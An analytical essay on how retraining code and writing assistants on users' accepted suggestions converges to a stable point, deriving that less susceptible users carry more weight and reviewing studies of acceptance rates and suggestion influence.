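# Which users set the stable point when a code or writing assistant is retrained on what they accept

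## How retraining on accepted suggestions reaches a stable point

A code assistant is a program inside an editor that predicts what a programmer will type next and suggests it. It usually shows an inline suggestion, which is dimmed text at the cursor that may finish the current line or fill in a whole function. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, the programmer presses Tab to accept the suggestion or Escape to dismiss it. They can also accept just the next word or line, or keep typing. Writing assistants in email and word processors work in much the same way.

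The companies that make these assistants can train the next version on what users did with the last one. The model then affects what people write, and what they write goes back into the model. After enough rounds, this loop may settle on a model that further retraining no longer changes. Users share one model but don't all want the same code, so the settled model may reflect some users' habits more than others'. A common guess is that it favors the users whom the assistant influences most easily. Testing that guess requires describing the loop precisely, starting with the keystrokes.

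### What the keystrokes record

Microsoft's interface file for inline suggestions in VS Code defines three possible outcomes for each suggestion. "Accepted" and "Rejected" both require an explicit action by the user. "Ignored" covers the remaining cases, in which a newer suggestion replaced the old one or the user typed something else. An ignored suggestion also carries a flag for whether what the user typed conflicted with it, which is useful because a suggestion can be right even if it goes unused.

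Training often discards these distinctions. In *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers for JetBrains code editors to decide when a suggestion is worth showing. They counted accepted suggestions as positive examples and both ignored and rejected ones as negative. Users accepted about 31% of the suggestions they saw, a figure known as the acceptance rate.

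The most direct way to train on records of what users accept and reject is to treat them as a reward. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does this with its Tab model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* gives a simplified scoring rule: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with probability p of acceptance then scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so showing it scores higher than showing nothing only when p exceeds 0.25. Cursor takes one and a half to two hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next training step. It produces a new version of its coding agent about every five hours.

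Companies can also train on the text itself. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub's terms have allowed it to train on interactions with its Copilot assistant by individual subscribers who do not opt out. This data includes suggestions they accepted or modified and the code around the cursor. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), it can also include snippets from work in a private repository, but not the repository's stored contents. JetBrains' *Product Data Collection and Usage Notice* likewise permits training on edit history, though commercial users must explicitly consent.

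Accepted suggestions can get back into a model's training data even if the company logs nothing. *Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes a JetBrains completion model for which older datasets were supplemented with fresh open-source code. Among users of the company's cloud completion, all types of completion combined, including the editor's older built-in one, produced 38% of the characters in C and C++ and 49% in Java. Some of that code presumably ends up in public repositories, where it can be collected for the next round of training.

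Acceptance can steer a model even when nobody trains on it. For a Copilot model that predicts a programmer's next edit, GitHub recorded editing sessions from internal volunteers, then compared promising versions on live users by how often people accepted or hid the suggestions, so a version that annoys people doesn't ship. The code editor Zed weakens the feedback loop by taking starting states from users, such as the cursor position and recent edits, and having a larger model generate the continuations. Zed's small model learns to reproduce those continuations, so it imitates users only indirectly.

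Engineers already have to work around a deployed model's effect on its own training data. To train new classifiers, de Moor and colleagues had to switch off the existing ones because they would have biased the labels.

### A model that fits the data it causes

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) gave this kind of feedback its standard mathematical form in *Performative Prediction*. In their notation, θ is the model, meaning the numbers that determine its behaviour. Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one distribution, whatever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which assigns to each model the distribution of data that people produce while it is deployed. The map stays fixed, so deploying the same model in March and again in October yields data from the same distribution. This is an idealisation, because programmers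 learn in the meantime and may respond differently to the same model.

Retraining then has a simple description. Deploy the current model θₜ, collect data from D(θₜ), and fit the next model to them:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

Here z is one record, ℓ is the loss (how badly the model predicts that record) and E is the average. This procedure is called *repeated risk minimization*. A *stable point* is a model that the procedure returns unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces.

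That is a weaker property than it may sound. The *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest loss on the data that it causes itself:

θ_PO = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The two formulas differ only in the last symbol. Retraining holds the data fixed while varying the model, whereas the optimum accounts for the fact that a different model would have produced different data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, describe this as the difference between learning and steering. A model can predict well because it has learned what people do, or because it has steered them toward behavior that is easier to predict. They compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that counts against what they already believe.

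Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the gap between the stable point and the optimum with a biased coin. The outcome is 1 with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where X is a feature equal to +1 or −1, μ is the coin's own bias, and ε is how strongly the model's forecast, ½ + θX, shifts the outcome. The stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimum is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). For example, if μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the stable point is about 0.22 and the optimum is 0.25. The optimal forecast overstates the coin's actual bias because a more extreme forecast makes the coin more biased, and a more biased coin is easier to predict.

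### When the loop converges

Nothing so far guarantees that retraining settles. Whether it does depends on how strongly the data react to the model, and Perdomo and colleagues measure this by *sensitivity*, written ε. A map has sensitivity ε if changing the model by some amount never moves the data by more than ε times that amount:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counting work as the probability moved times the distance it travels. Two properties of the loss also matter. Its strong convexity, γ, is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. Its smoothness, β, is an upper limit on how much the slope of the loss changes when a record changes by one unit. Repeated risk minimization converges to a unique stable point if

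ε < γ/β,

that is, if the sensitivity is below the ratio of strong convexity to smoothness.

If the deployed model moves by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which shifts the slope of the average loss by at most εβ. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, this moves the minimum by at most εβ/γ. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the gap between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is below 1, the gap shrinks every round, and after k rounds the model's distance from the stable point is at most (εβ/γ)ᵏ times its initial distance.

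Retraining can converge to a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example where deploying a model θ always produces the record z = εθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². The deployed model's loss is therefore (γ/2 − εβ)θ², and the stable point is θ = 0. When ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, the coefficient is negative, so θ = 0 has the highest loss of any model, yet retraining still converges to it.

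Without a limit on sensitivity, a stable point may not exist. For example, if every outcome is 0 when the model predicts one half or more and 1 when it predicts less, retraining jumps between 0 and 1 forever. Even when a stable point exists, finding it can be infeasible in practice. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, proved that just past the threshold the task is as hard as computing Nash equilibria in general games, for which researchers don't expect an efficient method. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, got around this by deploying a random mixture of models, which can be stable however people respond.

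The loss of a large language model is not strongly convex in its parameters, so the theorem as stated does not apply to a commercial assistant. It does apply to models simple enough to solve by hand, and these are enough to show which direction different users move the stable point.

### Accepting a suggestion and being influenced by it

How much the model changes the data it is retrained on depends on what users end up writing, and the acceptance rate is a poor measure of that. If a programmer is about to type a loop, sees the same loop suggested, and presses Tab, the log records an acceptance, but the code is the same as it would have been without the suggestion. De Moor and colleagues, drawing on earlier observations of programmers, call this use of completion "accelerative", meaning that the developer knows what they want and uses the tool to get there faster. Others use it to explore,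 relying on the tool for an approach, and their acceptances are more likely to change the code.

The loop responds to *susceptibility*, s, which is how far a user's output moves toward what the assistant suggests. A user with s = 0 writes exactly as they would have without the assistant, and one with s = 1 copies its suggestions.

Two users can have the same acceptance rate but different susceptibilities. Two invented developers, Dana and Lee, would each follow a certain convention in 80% of cases without the assistant, which suggests it in a random half of cases. Dana decides beforehand what to write and accepts a suggestion only if it matches. It matches in 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of cases, so Dana's acceptance rate is 50%, and Dana's code still follows the convention 80% of the time. Lee accepts every second suggestion without much thought and otherwise writes from habit. Lee's acceptance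 rate is also 50%, but Lee's code follows the convention in 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65% of cases. Dana's susceptibility is 0 and Lee's is 0.5, a difference that nobody could detect from a log of acceptance rates alone. A user who reads every suggestion and picks up the assistant's style, but accepts nothing, has an acceptance rate of 0 and a susceptibility above 0. How much real users differ on either measure is an empirical question.

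### One group, retrained alone

The rest of the discussion uses a minimal example of such a loop, with illustrative numbers rather than measured ones. The model makes one stylistic choice, whether to use convention A, which might be annotating each function with the types of its arguments. The share of cases in which it uses A is θ. The users are newer and experienced developers, in equal numbers. Without the assistant, newer developers would use A in 20% of cases and experienced developers in 80%. These baseline preferences average 50%, so a model trained on code that both groups wrote unaided starts at θ = 0.50.

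Once the assistant is running, a group with baseline b and susceptibility s uses A in a fraction (1 − s)b + sθ of cases. This is the simplest rule that mixes a person's habit with the assistant's, and a different rule could change the outcome. The training data consist of all the code the group then writes, including both accepted suggestions and code typed by hand.

Suppose only the newer developers' code goes into retraining, and their susceptibility is 0.6. With the model at 0.50, they use A in 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.38 of cases. The best fit to those data is θ = 0.38. With that model deployed, they use A in 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.38 ≈ 0.31 of cases. The next two rounds give 0.26 and 0.24, and later rounds approach 0.20.

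If each case is scored 1 when it uses A and 0 when it doesn't, and the loss is the squared error, then γ and β both equal 2 and the threshold γ/β is 1. The sensitivity equals the susceptibility, 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the convergence condition holds. The distance to 0.20 should shrink to 0.6 times its previous value each round, and it does, going from 0.30 to 0.18 to 0.108.

The performative optimum differs from the stable point. At the stable point, the average loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A model that never used A would reduce the group's own use of it to 8%, and its loss would be 0.08, the lowest any model can reach here. It would halve the error by leading newer developers to leave out most of the annotations they wanted to write. The optimum is defined only by prediction error, so it isn't necessarily better for the developers.

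As long as the group's susceptibility s is below 1, it affects how fast retraining reaches a stable point but not where that point is. At a stable point θ = (1 − s)b + sθ, which simplifies to θ = b, the group's own baseline. After ten rounds the model is at 0.202 with s = 0.6 but still at about 0.305 with s = 0.9, because when people mostly copy the assistant, most of the retraining data is its own output. At s = 1 all of the data is its own output, and the model stays where it started. By the same argument, retraining only on what experienced developers accept would bring the model to 0.80. The question of who dominates therefore arises only when users with different baselines share a model, since it cannot be at both 0.20 and 0.80.

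## How far users differ in accepting suggestions and in being influenced by them

The susceptibility of 0.6 for newer developers was an assumption. The common guess also assumes that newer developers accept more of an assistant's suggestions and change their code more because of them. Acceptance is fairly easy to check because companies already log it. Measuring how much the suggestions change developers' code requires an experiment, and far fewer people have run one.

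### Who accepts more autocomplete suggestions

The largest set of figures comes from *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023), which analyzed the logs of 934,533 users from Copilot's first year on general release. These users accepted about 30% of suggestions on average. The paper used the average number of actions a developer had carried out in GitHub repositories before starting with Copilot as a proxy for experience, so this comparison included only users with earlier activity on the site. The least active fifth accepted 31.9% of suggestions, compared with 26.2% for the most active fifth.

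The proxy is rough, since an engineer with fifteen years of work on code kept off GitHub and only a few commits there would fall in the bottom fifth. Users in different fifths probably also write different kinds of code, and routine code is easier for a model to predict, so some of the gap may come from what they were writing.

Experience with the tool itself has the opposite effect. Dohmke and colleagues found that acceptance rose over users' first months with Copilot. The number of acceptances rose even when they compared each user only with that user's own earlier record. A "more experienced" user may therefore accept less if the experience is in programming, or more if it is with the assistant.

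Microsoft had better records of its users, including each developer's hire date and job level. In an experiment that began in September 2022, it offered Copilot to a random half of 1,746 developers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) splits these developers at the median in three ways: by tenure, by job level, and by pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review) completed before the experiment.

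| Source | Basis of comparison | Acceptance, lower group | Acceptance, higher group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dohmke and colleagues | Prior GitHub activity, bottom and top fifths | 31.9% | 26.2% | – |
| Cui and colleagues | Tenure, halves | 25.4% | 24.3% | 0.14 |
| Cui and colleagues | Job level, halves | 25.2% | 24.7% | 0.51 |
| Cui and colleagues | Earlier productivity, halves | 25.9% | 24.2% | 0.01 |

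The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the two halves did not really differ. Chance could easily produce the gaps by tenure and level. The productivity gap is harder to attribute to chance, even allowing for the three splits that Cui and colleagues tried, but it is only 1.7 percentage points. The GitHub gap is wider, partly because the top and bottom fifths of any group differ more than its two halves do.

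Microsoft randomized access to Copilot but could not randomize tenure, so these comparisons are still observational. They also leave out developers who never started using Copilot. Newer hires were more likely to try it and to keep using it, which affects how much data they supply.

Both sets of figures describe autocomplete between 2022 and 2024, running on models much weaker than today's. Newer or less productive developers accept modestly more suggestions, which only just supports the first half of the common picture.

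### Coding agents reverse the pattern

A coding agent takes an instruction in ordinary language, edits files and runs commands on its own, and leaves the user to accept or reject the result. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied agent use in Cursor in 2025, with usage data on 86,665 developers. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a Research-Driven Engineering Leadership newsletter issue on the study, reports that acceptance was 6% higher for each standard deviation (6.6 years) of work experience. The relationship held after controls for role, sector and seniority were added. Less experienced workers, however, were more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions.

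LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports Sarkar's explanation that agents may shift the work from typing code to instructing an agent and evaluating its output. A user who describes the task well gets code closer to what they wanted and has less reason to reject it. The data fit this explanation reasonably well. Experienced developers asked for a plan before any code more often, by 1.6 percentage points per standard deviation, and people who planned first accepted more.

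If experienced developers accept more code only because they specify it better, their high acceptance mostly shows that they got what they asked for. But designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, and they seem unlikely to specify code better than engineers. They may be less able or less inclined to find fault with it, so a high acceptance rate can reflect either good specifications or weak scrutiny.

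*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, reports that users committed 59.4% of all the code the agents produced. The share was 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, where the user leaves the coding almost entirely to the agent. The higher share has the same ambiguity, since the agent's output may have suited those users better, or they may have looked at it less closely.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, against 5% for new users. They approve in advance and step in when something looks wrong, so an approval in the log need not reflect any judgment about a particular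 piece of code. Experience here again means experience with the tool, and automatic approval rises with it, as acceptance of Copilot's suggestions rises over time.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives one reason to doubt that experienced users are influenced less. A model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated each user's expertise at the task in hand. A typical novice's prompt led to roughly 600 words of output, and a typical expert's to 3,200. In the average session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as what code to write.

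Whether to annotate a function with the types of its arguments is a decision about how to do a task. Developers who care can state their conventions in the prompt or in a file that the agent reads. If they don't, the agent decides, and an expert who delegates five times as much text per prompt as a novice may end up with more of the model's habits in their code. This is an inference, because Anthropic did not measure which code users kept or whose conventions it followed.

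Users may also edit an agent's code after accepting it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated. All of them reported having to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to clean it up. Three quarters said they read every line.

### What predicts an acceptance

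A developer's own record predicts whether they will accept a suggestion much better than their experience group does. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained six months of logs from a large technology company, covering about 66,000 suggestions to 113 developers on 12 projects. They looked for features that differed between accepted and rejected suggestions, and counted a difference only if it was statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice.

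The developer's acceptance ratio over the previous seven days passed both tests, as did the project's ratio. Jiang and colleagues built a model on these and a few other features, and it predicted the outcome correctly 92% of the time on a data set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. Its two most important inputs were the developer's past acceptance ratio and the version of the editor, which tracked changes in the underlying model.

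Acceptance therefore looks fairly stable, either because of the person's habits or because of the kind of code they work on. The logs contain no measure of experience, so we can't tell whether the habitual accepters are junior. How often and how heavily a developer edited suggestions after accepting them did not distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected ones. This is weak evidence that readiness to accept and readiness to rewrite are different traits.

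Jiang and colleagues also cite earlier research in which one of the strongest predictors of acceptance was how closely the suggestion resembled the code that the developer eventually wrote. Developers may accept suggestions that match what they already intended to write, or their final code may resemble the suggestion because they accepted it.

### Why acceptance data cannot reveal susceptibility

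A stricter definition of acceptance helps with part of the problem. Ansible Lightspeed is an assistant that writes configuration files for Ansible, a system for automating IT work. In *Ansible Lightspeed* (2024), Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues proposed a "strong acceptance" rate, which counts a suggestion only if the user then edits less than half of it and leaves its critical parts unchanged. On this measure, users accepted 49.08% of multi-line suggestions. The measure excludes suggestions that people accept and then rewrite, but still counts those identical to what the user was about to type.

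A little algebra shows what is missing. Suppose that a user has something in mind before each suggestion appears. Let m be the share of suggestions that match it, p the probability that the user accepts a matching suggestion, and q the probability that the user accepts a conflicting one. Then

acceptance rate = mp + (1 − m)q.

Only an accepted conflict changes what the user writes. Take a user who would choose convention A in a fraction b of cases, and an assistant that suggests it in a fraction θ, regardless of what this user has in mind. Accepted conflicts remove A in b(1 − θ)q of cases and add it in (1 − b)θq. The net change is q(θ − b), so the user ends up with A in

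b + q(θ − b) = (1 − q)b + qθ

of cases. This is the rule from the running example with s = q. In this simple model, susceptibility is the acceptance rate for conflicting suggestions alone. The log mixes it with p and m, which have no effect on what the user writes.

Invented values can reproduce the GitHub gap exactly while reversing who is more influenced:

| | Matching share, m | Accepts a match, p | Accepts a conflict, q = s | Acceptance rate |
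|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less active | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.270 + 0.049 = 31.9% |
| More active | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.150 + 0.112 = 26.2% |

Here the more active developers accept a smaller share of suggestions and are twice as susceptible to their influence as the less active ones. There is no particular reason to believe these values, but they are consistent with the acceptance rates.

Measuring susceptibility requires comparing what the same kind of user writes under different suggestions, or with none. In the cleanest version, the assistant would suggest A in a random half of cases and the alternative in the other half. Under the mixing rule, the user writes A in (1 − s)b + s of the first set and (1 − s)b of the second. Subtracting the second share from the first cancels the baseline and leaves s. Lee, with a baseline of 80%, would use A in 90% of the first set and 40% of the second,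 which gives s = 0.5. Dana would use it in 80% of both, which gives s = 0. The experimenter needs only the finished code, not the acceptances.

### Experiments with writing assistants

Research on prose has come closest to this design. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant set up to argue that it is, others had one set up to argue that it isn't, and a control group wrote without help. Independent judges rated the opinions in the posts. People with either assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the position it was set up to support.

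So susceptibility is well above zero for the average writer, at least on a question that many people don't feel strongly about. The differences were larger among participants who finished quickly. Quick writers probably rely more on suggestions, which would link acceptance to influence, but people without much of an opinion may also write quickly.

In a follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 2,582 people. The attitudes participants reported after the writing task moved toward the assistant's position. Most did not notice the bias, and warning them about it before or after the task did not prevent the shift. This goes beyond susceptibility to suggestions, because users' baseline views seem to have moved.

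Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had people talk freely with chatbots that had a liberal or conservative slant. Participants shifted toward the chatbot's side even when it opposed their own party. Those who knew more about AI shifted less, but the correlation was weak. The experiment also used chatbot conversations, which are very different from inline suggestions.

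The most useful comparison between groups comes from *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha. They had 118 people in India and the United States write short pieces on culturally specific subjects, such as food and festivals, with or without autocomplete suggestions. Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions, and Americans accepted 19%. The Indian participants also edited the accepted suggestions more, and the assistant saved them less effort. Their writing moved toward American style when they had suggestions.

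In this case the Indian writers accepted more suggestions and also changed more than the Americans. They may have changed more because they started further from the assistant, whose suggestions were already close to how Americans write, rather than because they were more susceptible. Under the mixing rule a user moves by s(θ − b), the susceptibility multiplied by the distance from the assistant. If both groups had a susceptibility of 0.3, and one started 0.6 away from the assistant and the other 0.1 away, the first would move by 0.18 and the second by only 0.03. Estimating s for each group would require dividing its movement by its starting distance, or repeating the experiment with an assistant that writes in an Indian style.

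Language skill may matter too. *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input and Composition Behaviour of Native and Non-Native English Writers* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021) reports an experiment in which 156 people wrote emails with zero, one, three or six phrases suggested at once. Extra suggestions helped people find ideas but slowed them down, and non-native speakers benefited more from having several. Someone who can't think of a phrase in a second language has a weaker preference to set against the suggestion, so a higher q would be plausible. But a writer can also benefit from a suggestion because it contains the exact words they were looking for, so the reported benefit doesn't measure a shift toward the assistant.

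Suggestions can change a text even when they don't favor an opinion. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, found that people who captioned images with a predictive keyboard wrote shorter captions, with fewer words the system had not predicted. That effect is closer to the coding case, where nobody at the company is trying to promote type annotations and the model suggests what was most common in its training data.

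### Experiments with programmers

Experiments on code have mostly asked whether programmers accept bad suggestions. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2024), Oh, Lee and colleagues gave 30 professional developers three programming tasks. Some used a chat-style assistant that the researchers had tampered with so that it proposed insecure code, some used a completion tool, and some used neither. Developers with the chat-style assistant were more likely to include insecure code than those in either of the other groups. This suggests that susceptibility depends partly on the tool. An assistant that writes a whole solution may influence the same person more than one that completes a line.

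Results for ordinary assistants are less consistent. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues studied 47 participants and found that those with an assistant wrote less secure code than those without one. Participants who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues found a much smaller effect among 58 students writing in C, whose rate of critical security bugs was at most 10% higher with an assistant than without.

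These experiments measured security flaws, so they may understate how much an assistant influences programmers' style. Programmers usually remove a security flaw when they notice it, but they may leave in a convention that is unfamiliar but harmless.

The best evidence that weaker programmers are easier to mislead is observational. Prather, Reeves and colleagues (2024), in *The Widening Gap*, watched 21 novice programmers solve a problem with AI tools and tracked their eye movements. Students who were doing well used the tools to produce code they already intended to write and ignored wrong suggestions. For struggling students, the tools compounded existing difficulties and could add new ones. The study doesn't compare novices with professionals, but it shows wide variation among novices, whom acceptance studies would treat as a single group.

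Cui and colleagues measured output in the Microsoft experiment, which randomly gave some developers an assistant and recorded all developers' tenure. Output rose by 27% to 39% among short-tenure developers and by 8% to 13% among longer-tenure ones, although the estimates were too noisy to establish a difference between the tenure groups. Comparing the conventions in code written by developers with and without the assistant, separately by tenure, would have come close to measuring susceptibility.

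### Whether high accepters are also the most influenced

Writers do seem to differ in how much they accept suggestions and are influenced by them. The Indian participants accepted more suggestions and their writing changed more, and people who wrote quickly ended up closer to the assistant's opinion. Neither result shows that these writers were more susceptible, because there are other possible explanations. For example, the Indian participants' writing may have started further from the assistant's, and the quick writers may have had weaker opinions.

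Among programmers, the link between accepting suggestions and being influenced by them is mostly conjecture. Struggling novices seem easier to lead astray, as is commonly assumed. But newer developers accept autocomplete suggestions only slightly more often than experienced developers do, and they accept agents' work less often. Experienced developers also delegate more of the detailed choices to agents. If high acceptance meant high susceptibility, experienced developers would become the more easily influenced group when they switched from autocomplete to agents. That might be true, but testing it would take an experiment with agents that compares the resulting code.

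The running example can still use 0.6 for newer developers, as long as nobody mistakes it for an estimate. Experienced developers need a separate value. Since the evidence doesn't show which group's value is higher, it is worth working out the stable point with the experienced developers' value above 0.6 and again with it below.

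## When users' own code drifts toward the suggestions

Suppose now that both groups share one assistant, and the company retrains it on everything they write while it is running. Under the mixing rule of the running example, newer developers shape the next model less than the other group does, even though their code contains more of the assistant's suggestions.

### How much each user counts

Let user i supply a share wᵢ of the training data, and let bᵢ and sᵢ be that user's baseline and susceptibility. While model θₜ is running, the user chooses convention A in (1 − sᵢ)bᵢ + sᵢθₜ of cases. Under squared error the best fit to pooled data is their average, so the next model is

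θₜ₊₁ = Σwᵢ(1 − sᵢ)bᵢ + s̄θₜ,

where s̄ = Σwᵢsᵢ is the average susceptibility. At a stable point the same θ stands on both sides. Moving s̄θ to the left and dividing by 1 − s̄, which equals Σwᵢ(1 − sᵢ), gives

θ* = Σwᵢ(1 − sᵢ)bᵢ / Σwᵢ(1 − sᵢ).

The stable point is a weighted average of the users' baselines, with each user's weight proportional to wᵢ(1 − sᵢ). Among users who supply equal amounts of data, those least susceptible to the suggestions have the most weight.

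In the running example, newer developers keep their baseline of 0.20 and susceptibility of 0.6, while experienced developers have a baseline of 0.80 and now a susceptibility of 0.2. Retraining takes the model from 0.50 to 0.56, then 0.584, and eventually to 0.60. Newer developers end up using A in 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 44% of cases, up from 20%. Experienced developers go from 80% to 76%. Newer developers therefore change their code six times as much as experienced developers do, even though their preferences count half as much in the retrained model.

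The result depends on the value chosen for experienced developers:

| Experienced developers' s | Weight of newer : experienced | Stable point | Newer developers' use of A | Experienced developers' use of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 : 2 | 0.60 | 44% | 76% |
| 0.6 | 1 : 1 | 0.50 | 38% | 62% |
| 0.8 | 2 : 1 | 0.40 | 32% | 48% |

Experience in itself gives developers no weight in where the model settles. If experienced developers are more susceptible to the suggestions, perhaps because they delegate more to agents, the model settles closer to what newer developers want.

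The formula can also be written as

θ* = b̄ − Cov(s, b)/(1 − s̄),

where b̄ is the average baseline and Cov(s, b) is the covariance, which is positive if the users who like A are also the more susceptible ones. When susceptibility has nothing to do with preference, the covariance is zero and the model settles at the plain average, however much individuals differ. So a company that wants to know whether its assistant is drifting away from its users' average preference doesn't need to know who is susceptible in general. It needs to know whether the people who favor a given convention are more susceptible on that convention than the people who don't.

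Dividing by 1 − s̄ makes the same covariance matter more when everyone relies heavily on the assistant. A user with s = 0.10 counts only about 6% more than one with s = 0.15, but a user with s = 0.90 counts twice as much as one with s = 0.95. Small differences between users may hardly matter with inline completion, but they could determine the outcome with agents that write most of the code, where they would be hard to measure precisely enough.

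### Why copied code carries so little weight

When a developer copies a suggestion, the resulting training example matches what the model would already produce, so it pulls the next model toward the current one. Only code that developers write from their own habits can move the model in a particular direction, and newer developers write less of it.

We can see this by tracing a stylistic choice in the settled model back to its origin. The model learned it from code that is equally likely to be a newer or an experienced developer's. If the developer was writing from habit, the trail ends there. If the developer had copied a suggestion, the trail leads to the previous model and then to another developer's code. At each step, the trail ends at a newer developer's habit with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and at an experienced developer's habit with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4; otherwise it continues.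 It therefore ends at an experienced developer's habit twice as often. *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion* (Abebe, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) uses the same method, taken from earlier work, for opinions passed around a social network.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves a general version of the point. If outcomes are the sum of a part that doesn't depend on the model, αf*, and a part that does, βf, then retraining under squared error settles at αf*/(1 − β) whenever β is between 0 and 1. In Hardt's illustration, clicks on a platform are 90% due to the model's ranking and 10% due to the quality of the item, and repeated retraining still settles on quality. In the running example, the part that doesn't depend on the model is Σwᵢ(1 − sᵢ)bᵢ, and β is s̄. Hardt lets the strength of the feedback vary with the input but not with the user, so the theorem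 doesn't determine whose preferences make up the stable part. When users differ in how much they drift toward the suggestions, the stable part mostly reflects the preferences of those who resist.

Hardt also shows how to find β without waiting for the loop to settle. The model's last change divided by the change before it is 0.024/0.06 = 0.4, which is the average susceptibility. A company that keeps separate records for each group could also estimate each group's susceptibility. Newer developers use A in 38% of cases with the first model and 41.6% with the second. Their code has moved by 3.6 percentage points while the model moved by 6, so their susceptibility is 0.6. Comparing successive releases could thus partly substitute for the missing experiment. But other things change between releases too. If a team adopts a new style guide in the same month as a release, the company can't separate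 its effect from the model's, and Hardt notes that the ratio no longer identifies β once the environment drifts.

### When a group copies everything

If newer developers copied every suggestion (s = 1), their weight would be zero. The model would settle at 0.80, the experienced developers' baseline. Newer developers would use A in 80% of cases, although they would choose it in only 20% on their own. This gap would not be visible in the data, because the model would fit both groups perfectly.

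If everyone had s = 1, the model would stay at its starting value, whether that was 0.50 or anything else, just as it does when a single group copies everything. Hardt finds the same for language models trained only on their own output. In that case, the stable point reflects the preferences of whoever wrote the code that the first model learned from.

In principle, a single user who resists the suggestions is enough to give the loop a stable point. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents* (Li, Yau and Wai, 2022) proves that when several populations share a model, convergence depends on their average sensitivity, so the less sensitive populations can stabilize a loop that would diverge for the others alone. But the loop may converge so slowly that the stable point hardly matters. Suppose one user in a thousand moves only 20% of the way toward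 the suggestions (s = 0.2) and the rest copy everything. The stable point is that one user's baseline. Each round closes 0.08% of the remaining distance to it, so getting halfway takes about 866 rounds, or 72 years of monthly retraining.

The calculation so far assumes that the company trains each model only on the latest round of data. If it keeps all its data in one growing pool, the stable point is the same, but Hardt's result for accumulating data implies much slower convergence. If the pool starts at the size of one round's data, the model in the running example needs about 56 rounds to cover 90% of the distance from 0.50 to 0.60, compared with three when the company discards old data. Over any realistic period, the original training data may therefore have more influence than the formula suggests.

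Code from before the assistant's release matters even more if the company mixes a fixed share of it into every round. This archive is equivalent to a user with s = 0. Suppose it makes up a quarter of the data and averages 0.50, and the two groups split the rest equally. The weights are then 0.25 for the archive, 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.15 for newer developers and 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.30 for experienced ones. The archive has 36% of the total weight, and the model settles at about 0.56.

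### The assistant as a hub in a network of opinions

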